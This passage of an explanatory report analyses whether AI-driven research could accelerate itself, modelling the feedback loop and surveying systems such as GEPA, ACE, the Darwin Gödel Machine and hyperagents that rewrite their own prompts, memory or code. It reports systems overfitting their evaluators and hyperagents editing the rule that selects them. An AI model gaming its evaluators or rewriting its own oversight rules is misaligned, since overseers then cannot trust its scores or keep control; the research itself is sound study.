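- Greater difficulty lowers the pace by β per cent.
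- Greater research effort raises the pace by λ × h × k per cent.

The pace rises if the gain is larger than the loss, λ × h × k > β. Dividing by β gives the condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

(λ/β) × h × k > 1

The ratio λ/β, called the *return to R&D*, is the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1% and stays there. The condition therefore multiplies three responses that form a loop, from effort to efficiency, from efficiency to capability, and from capability back to effort. This condition is the premise missing from Good's argument for an intelligence explosion.

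In the model, a doubled pace is also compatible with a weak loop. If λ and β are both 1, and AI doubles research effort once but never becomes more useful after that, the pace doubles immediately. But as efficiency approaches twice what it would otherwise have been, the extra difficulty cancels the extra effort, and the pace returns to its old level. A single measurement of the pace, such as METR's, can't distinguish this temporary speedup from the early stage of an explosion.

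*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, by the mathematician Mikhail Burtsev, reaches a similar condition by a different method. He divides the strength of the feedback by the rate at which research gets harder and calls the result a reproduction number, by analogy with epidemics, which grow only if each case causes more than one other on average. He stresses that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient for self-amplification. A company with a large budget can advance quickly with a number below 1, and a loop that has just passed 1 may be too slow at first for anyone to notice.

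### Putting numbers into the condition

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to R&D from two growth rates. If progress is steady, the return equals the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of effort, both on a logarithmic scale. They use the 2024 estimate that efficiency triples each year. They assume that effort tripled as well, because the number of staff at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. This gives a return of log 3 / log 3, or 1.

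Capability here is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Scores have risen by about 6.5 points each time training compute rose by a factor of 2.72 (the number e), so k is about 6.5 if capability is defined as e raised to the score. Gaining one point takes about 17% more compute or 17% better algorithms. A different scale would change k, but it would also change h in the opposite direction, so their product would stay the same.

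The condition is now

1 × h × 6.5 > 1

so h must be above about 0.15. Each additional point of capability has to raise research effort by about 15%. If switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made the whole of Anthropic's research 15% more productive, the condition would hold.

For an estimate of h, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any productivity gain from AI. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff reported, the gain was about 9% per point (log 4 divided by 16). The product is

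1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.6

With a product of 0.6, a 10% gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of about 6%, then 3.6%, and so on, for a total of about 25%. The loop multiplies the gain from each discovery by two and a half, but it can't sustain progress by itself because each further gain is smaller than the last.

Small changes to the inputs can reverse this conclusion. The table keeps k at 6.5 and changes one other assumption at a time, using estimates that other researchers consider plausible.

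| Assumption | Return to R&D | Gain in effort per point | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original calculation | 1.0 | 9% | 0.6 |
| Efficiency rises 10-fold a year, Anson Ho's best guess for all stages of training | 2.1 | 9% | 1.2 |
| Efficiency rises 1.57-fold a year, as Patel and Han found for pretraining | 0.4 | 9% | 0.2 |
| The fourfold gain applies only to human labour, at a third of research costs | 1.0 | 3% | 0.2 |

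The last row accounts for a mismatch in the original estimate. Staff reported how much more they could do, but their work is only one ingredient of research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If a company spends efficiently, a 1% increase in labour therefore raises research effort by about a third of 1%. They acknowledge that the gain in research is likely to be smaller than the gain on human tasks. The fourfold figure is also probably too high, and it came from staff using Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8.

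This evidence suggests that the product averaged below 1 over the period. It may be higher now, mainly because h is unlikely to be constant. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for research than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and an average over 16 points hides any rise towards the end. In October 2026, Anthropic staff who used the most capable internal model said that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Taken literally, that doubling would mean a gain of more than 15% per point if the newer model scored less than about 4.5 points higher than Mythos 5. METR considers these informal polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity is not the same as the company's.

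Anthropic has also tested whether Claude is getting better at deciding what to do next, the part of research where agents have been weakest. It collected 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed Claude the session up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whose step was better. Opus 4.5 beat the researcher 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview 64% of the time in April 2026. The rise suggests that Claude's judgement is improving, but the results don't show that it is better than the researchers', because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong.

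Better estimates would need figures that only the companies have, such as how much of their research budget they spend on running AI systems.

### Whether compute holds research back

Anthropic's progress only doubled, although staff said they could do 12 times as much. The staff may have overestimated, or the gain may have been smaller because research also needs compute. If labour counts for a third of research effort, as in the last row of the table, 12 times as much labour raises effort by a factor of 12^(1/3), or about 2.3.

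That calculation assumes that a company can partly make up for scarce compute with more labour. How easily it can do so is the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. This is the percentage by which a company shifts its mix from one input to the other when their relative price changes by 1%. Economists often write research effort as

R = (½·L^ρ + ½·E^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

where L is labour, E is experimental compute, and both start at 1. Suppose AI multiplies labour by 100 while compute stays the same.

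| Elasticity of substitution, σ | Research effort rises by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 2 | 30 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 |

When σ is above 1, researchers and compute are substitutes, so adding many AI researchers keeps research growing. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the shortage of compute limits research. At σ = 0.5, even infinitely many researchers would only double research effort with compute fixed.

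Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using figures from four AI companies for 2014 to 2024. As compute became cheaper relative to researchers, the companies used more of it per researcher, and Whitfill and Wu inferred σ from the size of this shift. Labour and compute came out as substitutes when the input was total research compute, but as complements when the input was the number of experiments that this compute could run at the scale of the leading models.

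The disagreement comes from what counts as more compute. Suppose a company has 100 units of research compute and a realistic experiment takes 10. Some years later it has 10,000 units, but models have grown and a realistic experiment takes 1,000. The company has 100 times the compute but can still run only ten realistic experiments. It has gained nothing if experiments must grow with the final run, but it has 100 times as much to work with if small experiments are good enough. Cunningham and colleagues regard the findings as inconclusive partly for this reason. Evidence on how well small runs stand in for large ones doesn't settle the question either, because small runs predict some gains well but miss others that appear only at scale.

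Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), are less worried that limited compute will slow progress. Better researchers can get more out of the same chips by choosing more informative experiments, stopping hopeless ones early, and not wasting days on a bug. Better algorithms also let experiments run on less compute. If training efficiency doubles, a company can train twice as many models to a given level of capability with the same chips.

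Their argument for an explosion driven by software alone applies once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling software quality then roughly doubles the research workforce, because the same chips support twice as much AI labour. If doubling the research effort more than doubles software quality, meaning the return to R&D is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. Cunningham and colleagues assume a return of exactly 1, at which each doubling would take as long as the last.

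Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated the size of such an explosion in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). They guessed that there was about a 60% chance it would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance it would compress more than ten. These are judgements based on a model with very uncertain inputs, and they apply only once AI can do the whole job.

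Scale-dependent algorithms are the hardest problem for this view. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate it with an extreme formula, in which T is training compute:

capability = min(A, T) × T

If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it any further does nothing until the company has more compute. Even a brilliant automated researcher would soon stop making progress if its supply of chips were fixed. But they also suggest that past algorithms may favour large runs only because companies kept making their runs larger and had no reason to look for anything else. An AI that had to work with a fixed amount of compute might look for methods that make better use of it, as university laboratories do. Nobody has shown how much improvement there is to find this way.

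In practice, companies can also add compute. A better model brings in more revenue and investment, which pay for more chips to train an even better model. Cunningham and colleagues show that including these economic loops makes acceleration easier to achieve. The loops are slower than a software loop because they require building data centres, and limits on electricity or money could constrain them. At least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

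### Growth spurts

AI helps much more with parts of training where results are easy to check, such as faster chip routines, than with parts where testing is expensive, such as new architectures. Progress will therefore probably come in *growth spurts*, in which the loop accelerates and then weakens as the parts that AI can't improve, or can't improve any further, begin to limit progress.

As with the faster kernel in Gemini's training, the share of the compute that AI can reduce limits the total saving. If a training run takes 100 units of compute and AI can improve only a part that takes 50, the run will still take at least 50 units, however much AI improves that part.

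The feedback fades well before the saving reaches that limit, because its strength depends on the share of total compute used by the part AI can improve. Suppose the product of responses around the loop would be 2.4 if AI could improve everything equally. If the improvable part initially uses 50 of 100 units of compute, the product is 1.2 and AI's progress on that part accelerates. Once AI has doubled that part's efficiency, it uses 25 of 75 units, or a third. The product is then 0.8, below the threshold of 1, after a saving of only a quarter of the original compute. Progress would accelerate again only if AI learned to improve the other part.

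A spurt can also end as an approach nears the limit of what it can achieve. In one of Burtsev's models, the difficulty of research is 2/(1 − x), where x is the fraction of the way to that limit. If the strength of the feedback is 6, the reproduction number starts at 3, drops to 1.5 halfway to the limit, and falls below 1 after two-thirds of the way. Burtsev suggests that a new architecture could move the limit and begin another spurt, but agents have not yet made a discovery of this kind.

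Some experimental evidence suggests that agents run out of improvements early. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR study from July 2026 that gave agents increasing budgets for speeding up the NanoGPT training run. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their results roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, and their returns diminished much more slowly. However, the curve for agents comes from a single run, and the point at which they run out of improvements probably depends on the model. In Prime Intellect's August test on the optimizer version of the competition, Claude Fable 5 was still finding improvements after a week, long after weaker models had stopped.

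A spurt could also affect only some abilities. An AI that becomes excellent at lowering training error and raising benchmark scores might speed up progress on those measures, while AI improves slowly at work without easily checked answers. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the loop needs only the abilities useful for finding better algorithms. Mathematics and programming could improve quickly while most of the economy changes gradually. METR's measurement at Anthropic fits this, since it covers well-specified tasks and does not show how fast other abilities are improving. Progress could still spread to other abilities, for instance if a narrow system found a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

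### Losses along the way, and the case for a faster loop

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert uses the term *lossy self-improvement* for a loop in which models help to build their successors but friction reduces each gain. For example, an agent may propose a good change that nobody has time to review, or one that helps in a small training run but not in the final one. An agent's work may also be delayed for weeks because two teams want the same chips.

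Burtsev's model accounts for such losses by multiplying the potential feedback by the fraction that survives testing, approval and training. If the reproduction number would be 1.5 without losses and 60% of the gain survives, the actual number is 0.9, and the loop fades. Losses may also grow as the loop succeeds. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. Claude already reviews proposed changes, but Anthropic tested this review on past claude.ai incidents and found that it would have caught only about a third of the bugs responsible.

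A company can also strengthen the loop without a better model by removing these losses. This doesn't necessarily require taking people out of the process, because they can preserve most of the gain by evaluating and adopting AI's contributions quickly.

The length of each cycle limits how fast even a loop without losses can run. If each generation takes six months and multiplies a gain by 1.5, the gain doubles about every ten months. Adding researchers doesn't change this unless they shorten the cycle. That pace would be very fast for most technologies, but much slower than the hours or days Yudkowsky thought possible for a program rewriting its own code.

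Measurements at a single company can miss part of the feedback, since companies learn from each other. For example, suppose two companies' loops each have a reproduction number of 0.7. If an improvement at either company also produces 0.4 of its value at the other, the number for the pair is 1.1. Gains would then grow across the pair, even though they would fade at either company alone. The secrecy that makes it hard for outsiders to check METR's findings may also weaken this effect.

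Anthropic has made the most direct argument that friction and missing originality won't stop the acceleration. It says that ideas on the scale of the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. Even if Claude never learned to choose research directions well, people could do that small part of the work while Claude did the rest, and each person would direct far more research than before. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark puts the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

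The argument makes a good case for a large speed-up but a less convincing one for a self-sustaining speed-up. A person who directs ten times as much research still has to share the same chips, and the work Claude does best is also the work most likely to run out of easy gains. Even if Clark's forecast came true, it would not show that the speed-up sustains itself, because a fully autonomous loop can still slow down.

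Earlier forecasts were more cautious. In August 2025, METR asked experts and experienced forecasters how likely it was that *effective compute* (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The experts' median answer was 20% and the forecasters' was 8%. Those answers look low compared with Anthropic's doubled pace a year later, although that pace is a different measure.

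METR saw no evidence at Anthropic that algorithms, compute or data would become a serious bottleneck over the following 12 months. It is not confident in this view, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation as it received more detailed information. Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published report, so the public can't tell what caused those changes.

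## Improving prompts, memory and tools around a fixed model, 2023–2026

Improvement through context needs no training runs. Since 2023, researchers have built many systems that rewrite the prompts, notes and tools around a fixed model, and some have more than doubled their scores on coding tests. The gains are most reliable when something checks each change, because models are still poor at writing their own instructions unaided.

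### How a fixed model can improve

A model works from the text in its context, so new text can change what it does, sometimes drastically. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) searched for instructions that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics. The search found a prompt that mixed the usual instructions with trivia, such as the fact that honey never spoils. With this prompt, the model's score fell from 76% to 10%, mainly because it started ending its answers with the words "final answer" instead of the number.

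Two systems from 2023 showed how an agent could use this to improve. Reflexion had an agent write down why it had failed at a task and read the note before trying again. Voyager, which played the video game Minecraft, saved programs that worked in a library of skills and looked them up for similar tasks. *Agentic Learner with Grow-and-Refine Multimodal Semantic Memory* (2025) points out that methods like Reflexion build context for a single interaction, so knowledge doesn't accumulate. Voyager's library matters because it keeps skills for later tasks.

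Suppose an agent has to add up a user's spending for March in a payments app. The app returns 20 payments at a time, and the agent adds up only the first 20. When its total turns out to be wrong, the agent rereads its attempt, notices that there were more pages, and saves a lesson: "When an app returns a list, keep requesting pages until one is empty." Its next task is to count the songs in a music library. The harness searches the saved lessons for any that resemble the task and puts this one into the context, and the agent counts every song. A week later, the agent uses a calendar app that repeats its last page when asked for a page beyond the end. No page is ever empty, so the agent keeps requesting pages until it runs out of time.

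The lesson was correct for the first two apps but too general. The agent could now narrow it, or it could wrongly conclude that the calendar app is slow and save a second bad lesson. The value of keeping the first lesson depends on how often the harness retrieves it for the right tasks. If the lesson raises the agent's success rate from 60% to 80% where it applies but lowers it from 60% to 20% where it doesn't, it helps overall only if more than two-thirds of retrievals are for tasks where it applies.

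### Evolving prompts

GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) evolves prompts much as AlphaEvolve evolves programs. It repeats three steps:

1. It picks a prompt from a pool, runs it on a few training tasks, and records the model's reasoning, its use of tools, the scores and any comments from the evaluator.
2. A language model reads the prompt and these records, works out which instructions led to the failures, and writes a new prompt.
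3. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same tasks. If the score rises, the prompt joins the pool and GEPA tests it on a larger set of tasks.

One of the prompts was for writing the second search query in a system that answers questions by searching documents twice. The original prompt was a single sentence that named the inputs and the output. GEPA turned it into a page of advice, including an instruction to look for what the first search had missed instead of rephrasing the question. For example, if the first search found the population of a small parish and the question was about the whole region, the second query should name the region.

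This method can learn from few attempts because it uses much more information from each one. Reinforcement learning typically reduces an attempt to a score, and a score of zero doesn't show why the attempt failed. This method can use feedback such as a compiler's error message, which may identify the exact line that caused the failure.

GEPA also picks which prompt to improve in proportion to the number of tasks on which each prompt is best, rather than always picking the one with the highest average. Suppose prompt A scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 on three tasks, and prompt B scores 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. A has the higher average, but B must contain something useful for the third task. GEPA keeps both, and picks A two-thirds of the time and B one-third. Across four benchmarks, this rule led to an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always improving the top prompt.

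Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights. Both started from Qwen3 8B, which has 8 billion weights. GRPO used 24,000 attempts on each benchmark, while GEPA used about 1,800 to 7,100, most of them to test new prompts.

| Benchmark | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
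| Checking claims against documents | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| Protecting private information | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| Following precise instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| Mixed mathematics | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| Competition mathematics | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GEPA did best on the two document tasks, where the original prompts left out a lot about how to do the job. Reinforcement learning did better in competition mathematics, where a longer explanation of the task probably helps less. The comparison therefore doesn't show that prompts can generally replace training, especially since it used only one small model.

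GEPA's prompts also worked on models they were not evolved for. GPT-4.1 Mini's average score rose from 53.0 to 65.2 with prompts evolved for it, and to 62.0 with unchanged prompts evolved for Qwen3 8B. Most of what GEPA had found was therefore about the tasks rather than one model's quirks.

### Keeping a playbook without losing it

A system that learns from thousands of tasks can store its lessons in notes that the model rewrites after each task, but the model may summarise too much. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) call this *context collapse* in *Agentic Context Engineering*, and give an example from AppWorld, a benchmark where agents use simulated apps such as email. After 60 steps, an agent's notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and its accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model rewrote them in 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it scored with no notes.

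Their method, ACE, stores the notes as a playbook of separate entries, each with an identifier and counts of how often it has helped or misled the agent. One copy of the model, the Generator, attempts a task and marks which entries were useful. A second, the Reflector, reads the attempt and draws lessons. A third, the Curator, turns those lessons into a few new or corrected entries. Ordinary code then adds them to the playbook and merges entries that mean nearly the same thing. Because no model rewrites the whole playbook, one bad step can't erase it.

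With the DeepSeek-V3.1 model, ACE raised the average AppWorld score from 42.4% to 59.4%, compared with 46.4% for GEPA. ACE took about 2.6 hours to build its playbook, while GEPA took 15 hours to find its prompts. Most of ACE's gain came from making small edits to the playbook. On the easier half of the benchmark, ACE gained 17.0 points with small edits but only 3.6 points when the model rewrote the full playbook each time.

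A long playbook makes each task more expensive to run. ACE's agents read about 366,000 tokens per AppWorld task, more than twice as many as the original agent. Much of this text is the same every time, so a provider can store the processed version and reuse it. In a test with GPT-5.1, this cut input costs by 83%.

ACE depends heavily on feedback. On AppWorld it worked nearly as well without the correct answers, because the agent could see whether its code had run. On a test of labelling figures in financial documents, ACE raised accuracy from 70.7% to 78.3% when it had the correct labels for practice examples. When it had to learn as it went without labels, accuracy fell to 67.3%.

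Zhang and colleagues also used the labelling test to measure the damage from bad lessons. They replaced the Reflector with one instructed to write harmful lessons. Accuracy fell to 66.7% when it did this at every step, but still reached 76.1% when it did so at every fifth step, so a playbook can tolerate a fair number of mistakes if most of its lessons are good.

Using a stronger model as the Reflector hardly helped. Accuracy was 78.3% when DeepSeek-V3.1 reflected on its own work and 78.5% when GPT-5.1 reflected on DeepSeek-V3.1's work. If that is typical, better models would do little to speed up this kind of self-improvement.

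### Agents that rewrite their own harness

Prompts and notes are only part of the harness. The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) can rewrite all of an agent's code, including its tools and workflow.

It starts with a simple coding agent, built around a fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that can run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The agent reads the logs from its own tests, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system tests the new agent on coding tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores low, for the same reason AlphaEvolve keeps some mediocre programs.

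After 80 rounds, the agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software, had risen from 20% to 50%. The original agent could only view or replace whole files, while later versions could view selected lines and replace short passages. Later versions also made several attempts at each task and had a model choose the best one. The agent found and built these changes itself, though a programmer could have thought of any of them.

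Most of the improvement carried over to another model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of Claude 3.5, the original agent scored 19.0% and the evolved one 59.5%. Some of it also carried over to other tasks. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, compared with 14.2% for the original. An agent evolved on Polyglot improved less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with 20% for the original.

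This loop comes closer to recursive self-improvement than GEPA's does. The same agent solves coding tasks and writes the next version of itself, so becoming a better programmer should help it improve itself. Zhang and colleagues tested this by having the original agent write every new version. The gains slowed much sooner, which suggests that the evolved agents were better at making improvements than the original.

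But even without any training, the run took about two weeks, because each new agent had to attempt dozens of coding tasks, and the most promising agents had to attempt up to 200.

### Letting the improver edit itself

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a procedure written by people decides what the agent should change next, and the agent can't edit it. The design also relies on the task being programming, since an agent that gets better at judging research papers doesn't get better at rewriting code as a result.

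Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction in *Hyperagents*. A *hyperagent* is a single program containing a *task agent* that does the work and a *meta agent* that can rewrite the whole program, including itself.

On Polyglot, the score rose from 0.084 to 0.267. The Darwin Gödel Machine's score had risen from 0.142 to 0.307 in the same number of rounds, so letting the improver edit itself made no clear difference to programming performance.

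Letting the meta agent change made a large difference on two other tasks. On predicting whether a conference had accepted or rejected a research paper, the score rose from 0.0 to 0.710. When the researchers kept the original meta agent, the typical score stayed at 0.0. On writing the reward used to train a simulated four-legged robot, the hyperagents scored 0.372, compared with 0.213 for the version with a fixed meta agent.

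The agent's judgement improved less than the rise from 0.0 to 0.710 suggests. The first agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, and a coin toss would have scored about 0.5. A reviewing agent built by people scored 0.630. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine adapted to the task by hand scored 0.590, which was not statistically significantly different from the hyperagents' score. The main advantage of hyperagents was that nobody had to adapt them by hand.

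The meta agents improved themselves mostly by keeping better records. One wrote code to track scores across versions and check whether they were rising. It also kept notes on why versions had failed. After one change, the task agent accepted 94% of papers and its accuracy dropped to 52%. The meta agent noted that the change had gone too far and wrote stricter rules for rejection.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether these habits were useful elsewhere. They gave hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robotics 50 rounds to produce an agent that could grade solutions to mathematics Olympiad problems. They then repeated the test with only one part of each hyperagent.

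| Part taken from the earlier runs | Gain in grading score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.000 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

This is some of the best evidence so far that a system can get better at improving things in general. The size of the gain is less impressive, because part of it came from fixing a format problem that had again made the task agents start at zero. The advantage also shrank over time. When the researchers let the meta agents keep rewriting themselves for 200 rounds, the experienced hyperagents reached 0.640 and new ones reached 0.610, a difference that is not statistically significant. Earlier experience helped the hyperagents early on, but it may not have raised the level they could eventually reach.

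Improvement was much slower from a strong starting point. The researchers had an experienced meta agent improve a grader that people had designed for the task. After 200 rounds, the grader's accuracy on the full benchmark had risen from 56.1% to 60.1%.

Zhang and colleagues say that they have not shown self-accelerating improvement. People still controlled the evaluator and the rule for choosing which agent to modify next. In an early test, the system could also edit that rule. The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving* reports that the rules the system found were better than choosing at random but worse than those people designed.

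### When models write their own instructions

GEPA, ACE and the hyperagents all try many changes and learn from the results. Without this feedback, models seem bad at writing instructions for themselves.

*SkillsBench* (2026) tests this with *skills*, folders of instructions that may also include examples and small programs. In one condition, an agent writes skills for a task, and a fresh copy of the agent then attempts the task with only those skills. In three combinations of model and harness, agents did 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points worse with these skills than with none. Skills curated by people improved their results by 18.2 to 24.8 points, so the agents could use good instructions but couldn't write them well.

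The size of the harm is uncertain. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, cites figures from an earlier version of the benchmark, in which self-written skills lowered scores by only 1.3 points. *FinSkillBench* (2026), which tests investment tasks, also found that self-written skills usually didn't help. But its agents had to write a skill, load it and solve the task within 12 turns, with no chance to test and correct the skill over many tasks. These results are evidence against relying on a model's first draft, but they don't contradict the gains from ACE.

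Instructions for a whole software project have had little effect either. Many projects include a file called AGENTS.md that tells coding agents how the code is organised and how to test it. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that agents followed these files and tested their work more thoroughly, but didn't solve significantly more tasks. The files may still make agents more efficient. They did in an earlier study described in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), but that study didn't control for how the agents received the file.

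A larger library also makes it harder for the agent to find the right skill. *SkillJuror* (2026) cites research showing that agents with large libraries can fail because they choose the wrong skill, not only because the extra text interferes. In the earlier example, the lesson about pages would cause no trouble if the harness retrieved it only for apps where it was true. But the tasks look alike, and the agent can see how the apps differ only after it has started work.

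### When a failure teaches the wrong lesson

An agent in ordinary use often gets only one attempt at each task. For example, it can't send an email again to test different wording. In *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, Hu (2026) studied agents that meet each task once and have to carry what they learn over to the next.

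Hu first tested whether the part of ACE that improves the playbook could itself learn from experience. He built two versions in which this part kept its own memory between tasks. In one of them, it also practised beforehand on tasks it could retry. Neither version was reliably better than ordinary ACE on AppWorld. With a smaller model, the version with only memory wrote a much longer playbook and did worse.

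This seems to conflict with the results for hyperagents, whose meta agents did benefit from memory, but the settings were very different. A hyperagent could test each change on the same set of tasks for 100 rounds, so its records from different rounds were comparable. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) also reports success in evolving the procedure that edits the context. Its method reached a higher training accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer attempts, but like the hyperagents, it learned from a set of training tasks.

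Hu then tried ACE on Toolathlon, a harder benchmark with more varied tasks, and found no consistent advantage over agents that didn't learn at all. To find out why, he examined 74 tasks that agents often failed. All 74 had some problem with the benchmark itself, and in only 35 did he also find good evidence of a mistake by the agent. Because he chose tasks that agents often failed, his results don't measure how common such problems are in the whole benchmark. They do show that an agent can fail without having done anything wrong. If it assumes that every failure is its own fault, it will save lessons about mistakes it didn't make.

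These systems can also overfit to their evaluators, as A-Evolve-Training did for a time. The Darwin Gödel Machine raised its score from 14% to 38% on the Polyglot tasks it used to compare agents, but its best agent scored 30.7% on the full benchmark. In one of GEPA's experiments, a version that also combined parts of different prompts chose a final prompt that had done well on its selection tasks. On new instruction-following tasks, this prompt scored 28.2%, compared with 36.9% for the starting prompt.

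### Whether memory can replace weight updates

Updating a model's weights while it is in use, called *continual learning*, is difficult because a day's work gives the model very little to learn from, and training on it can make the model forget other things.

*When Memories Get Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI may not need to solve this problem. After each task, the model would write a few short memories that always stay in its context, such as which language a company prefers, and detailed documents that it could look up when needed. Agents already do this to some extent, and the essay argues that a better version, which it calls "prosaic continual learning", could replace weight updates for most practical purposes.

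Space is a manageable problem, because a long context can hold weeks of memories. Suppose a model has a context of a million tokens and needs half of them for the task at hand. If it does ten tasks a day and saves 1,000 tokens of memories from each, the other half lasts 50 days. By then the developer may have released a better model, which could take over the memories and shorten them. The evolved prompts and harnesses that worked on new models lend some support to the idea that memories could carry over too.

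The essay acknowledges that today's models write poor notes. To write good ones, a model has to work out what information a fresh copy of itself would lack and predict how the copy will use it. The essay proposes training models to do this. A model would write notes after a task, new copies would use them on other tasks, and the reward would depend on how well the copies did. Most of these tasks would be similar to the first, but some would be completely different, so that the model also learned when to ignore a note. The essay doesn't report any test of this idea.

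A more serious objection is that notes can give a model information without making it more capable. A beginner who reads in a notebook that a grandmaster always plays the same opening will still lose to that grandmaster. GRPO's lead over GEPA in competition mathematics fits this objection, though that test has only 30 problems.

The essay largely accepts the point, but replies that adults also keep learning facts and skills without getting better at abstract reasoning, and that new models arrive every few months anyway. This is a reasonable answer for an agent that handles a company's phone calls, which mostly needs to learn how that company works. It is less convincing for an agent meant to improve AI itself, because the model's underlying ability would increase only when its developers train a new model.

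## How the two routes compare

Changing a model's context is cheaper and faster than changing its training algorithm, and far more people can do it. Better training algorithms help with a wider range of tasks and have so far brought much larger gains, although humans, not AI systems, found nearly all of these algorithms. The figures in the table come from different tests, so they give a sense of scale rather than an exact ranking.

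| | Context-based route | Algorithmic route |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | About $50 for a whole search, after which an agent solved ten more of 89 tasks | About $300,000 for one test at a thousandth of the size of a $300 million training run |
| Time until the gain is usable | 2.6 hours to build an ACE playbook | Months for each round of feedback from AlphaEvolve to Gemini |
| Who can attempt it | Anyone who can use a model | Anyone with a few chips for small models, but only companies with hundreds of millions of dollars for leading ones |
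| Effect on other tasks | A harness evolved on one coding test doubled the score on another | The learned optimizer VeLO beat a tuned Adam on all 83 small test tasks |
| After a change of model | Prompts evolved for one model gave another about three-quarters of the gain from prompts evolved for it | The best new optimizers' speed advantage over AdamW shrank from 1.4 times to 1.1 as models grew twelvefold |
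| Largest gains so far | From 20% to 50% on SWE-bench in 80 rounds | About 22,000 times less compute for the same performance between 2012 and 2023 |

The $50 example comes from *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a blog post about agent harnesses. An agent spent 17 hours editing the harness around the model Kimi K3, and the number of tasks solved on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, rose from 69 to 79. The changes were ordinary engineering, such as better retries and a way to detect when the model was stuck in a loop.

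A small training run also takes little compute, an average of 1.4 hours of chip time in Prime Intellect's first search. But it is only a proxy, so larger tests and a full training run still have to follow. A test of a new harness uses the real model, and the winning harness is ready to use as soon as the test ends.

Automatic harness search can still cost more than it is worth. *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study which found that, on a fixed budget, such a search did not consistently beat running the original agent several times or having it revise its answer. The cost of a search is spread over every task that uses the new harness. If a search costs $50 and repeated attempts would bring the same gain for an extra 10 cents per task, the search is cheaper after 500 tasks.

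Gains from context are also less dependable on new tasks. In HarnessOpt-Bench, which the blog post describes, agents edited a harness using feedback on some tasks and were then tested on hidden ones. Across 111 runs, the results varied sharply with the model and the task. In many scenarios in PAST-Bench, another benchmark, giving an agent its stored experience did not help.

Changing the model can undo some of the work on either route. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) notes that updating a model changes which harnesses work well with it. The problem is worse for improvements stored in weights, because developers generally can't transfer what one model has learned to another by copying its weights. They can reuse the training method, but they have to pay for the training again.

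### Prompts against reinforcement learning

In the most direct comparison so far, GEPA, which evolves prompts, beat the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO by an average of six points. Agrawal and colleagues also report that GEPA beat MIPROv2, previously the leading prompt optimizer, by more than 10%. The choice of method within a route can therefore matter about as much as the choice of route, and a better reinforcement learning set-up might have closed the gap with GEPA.

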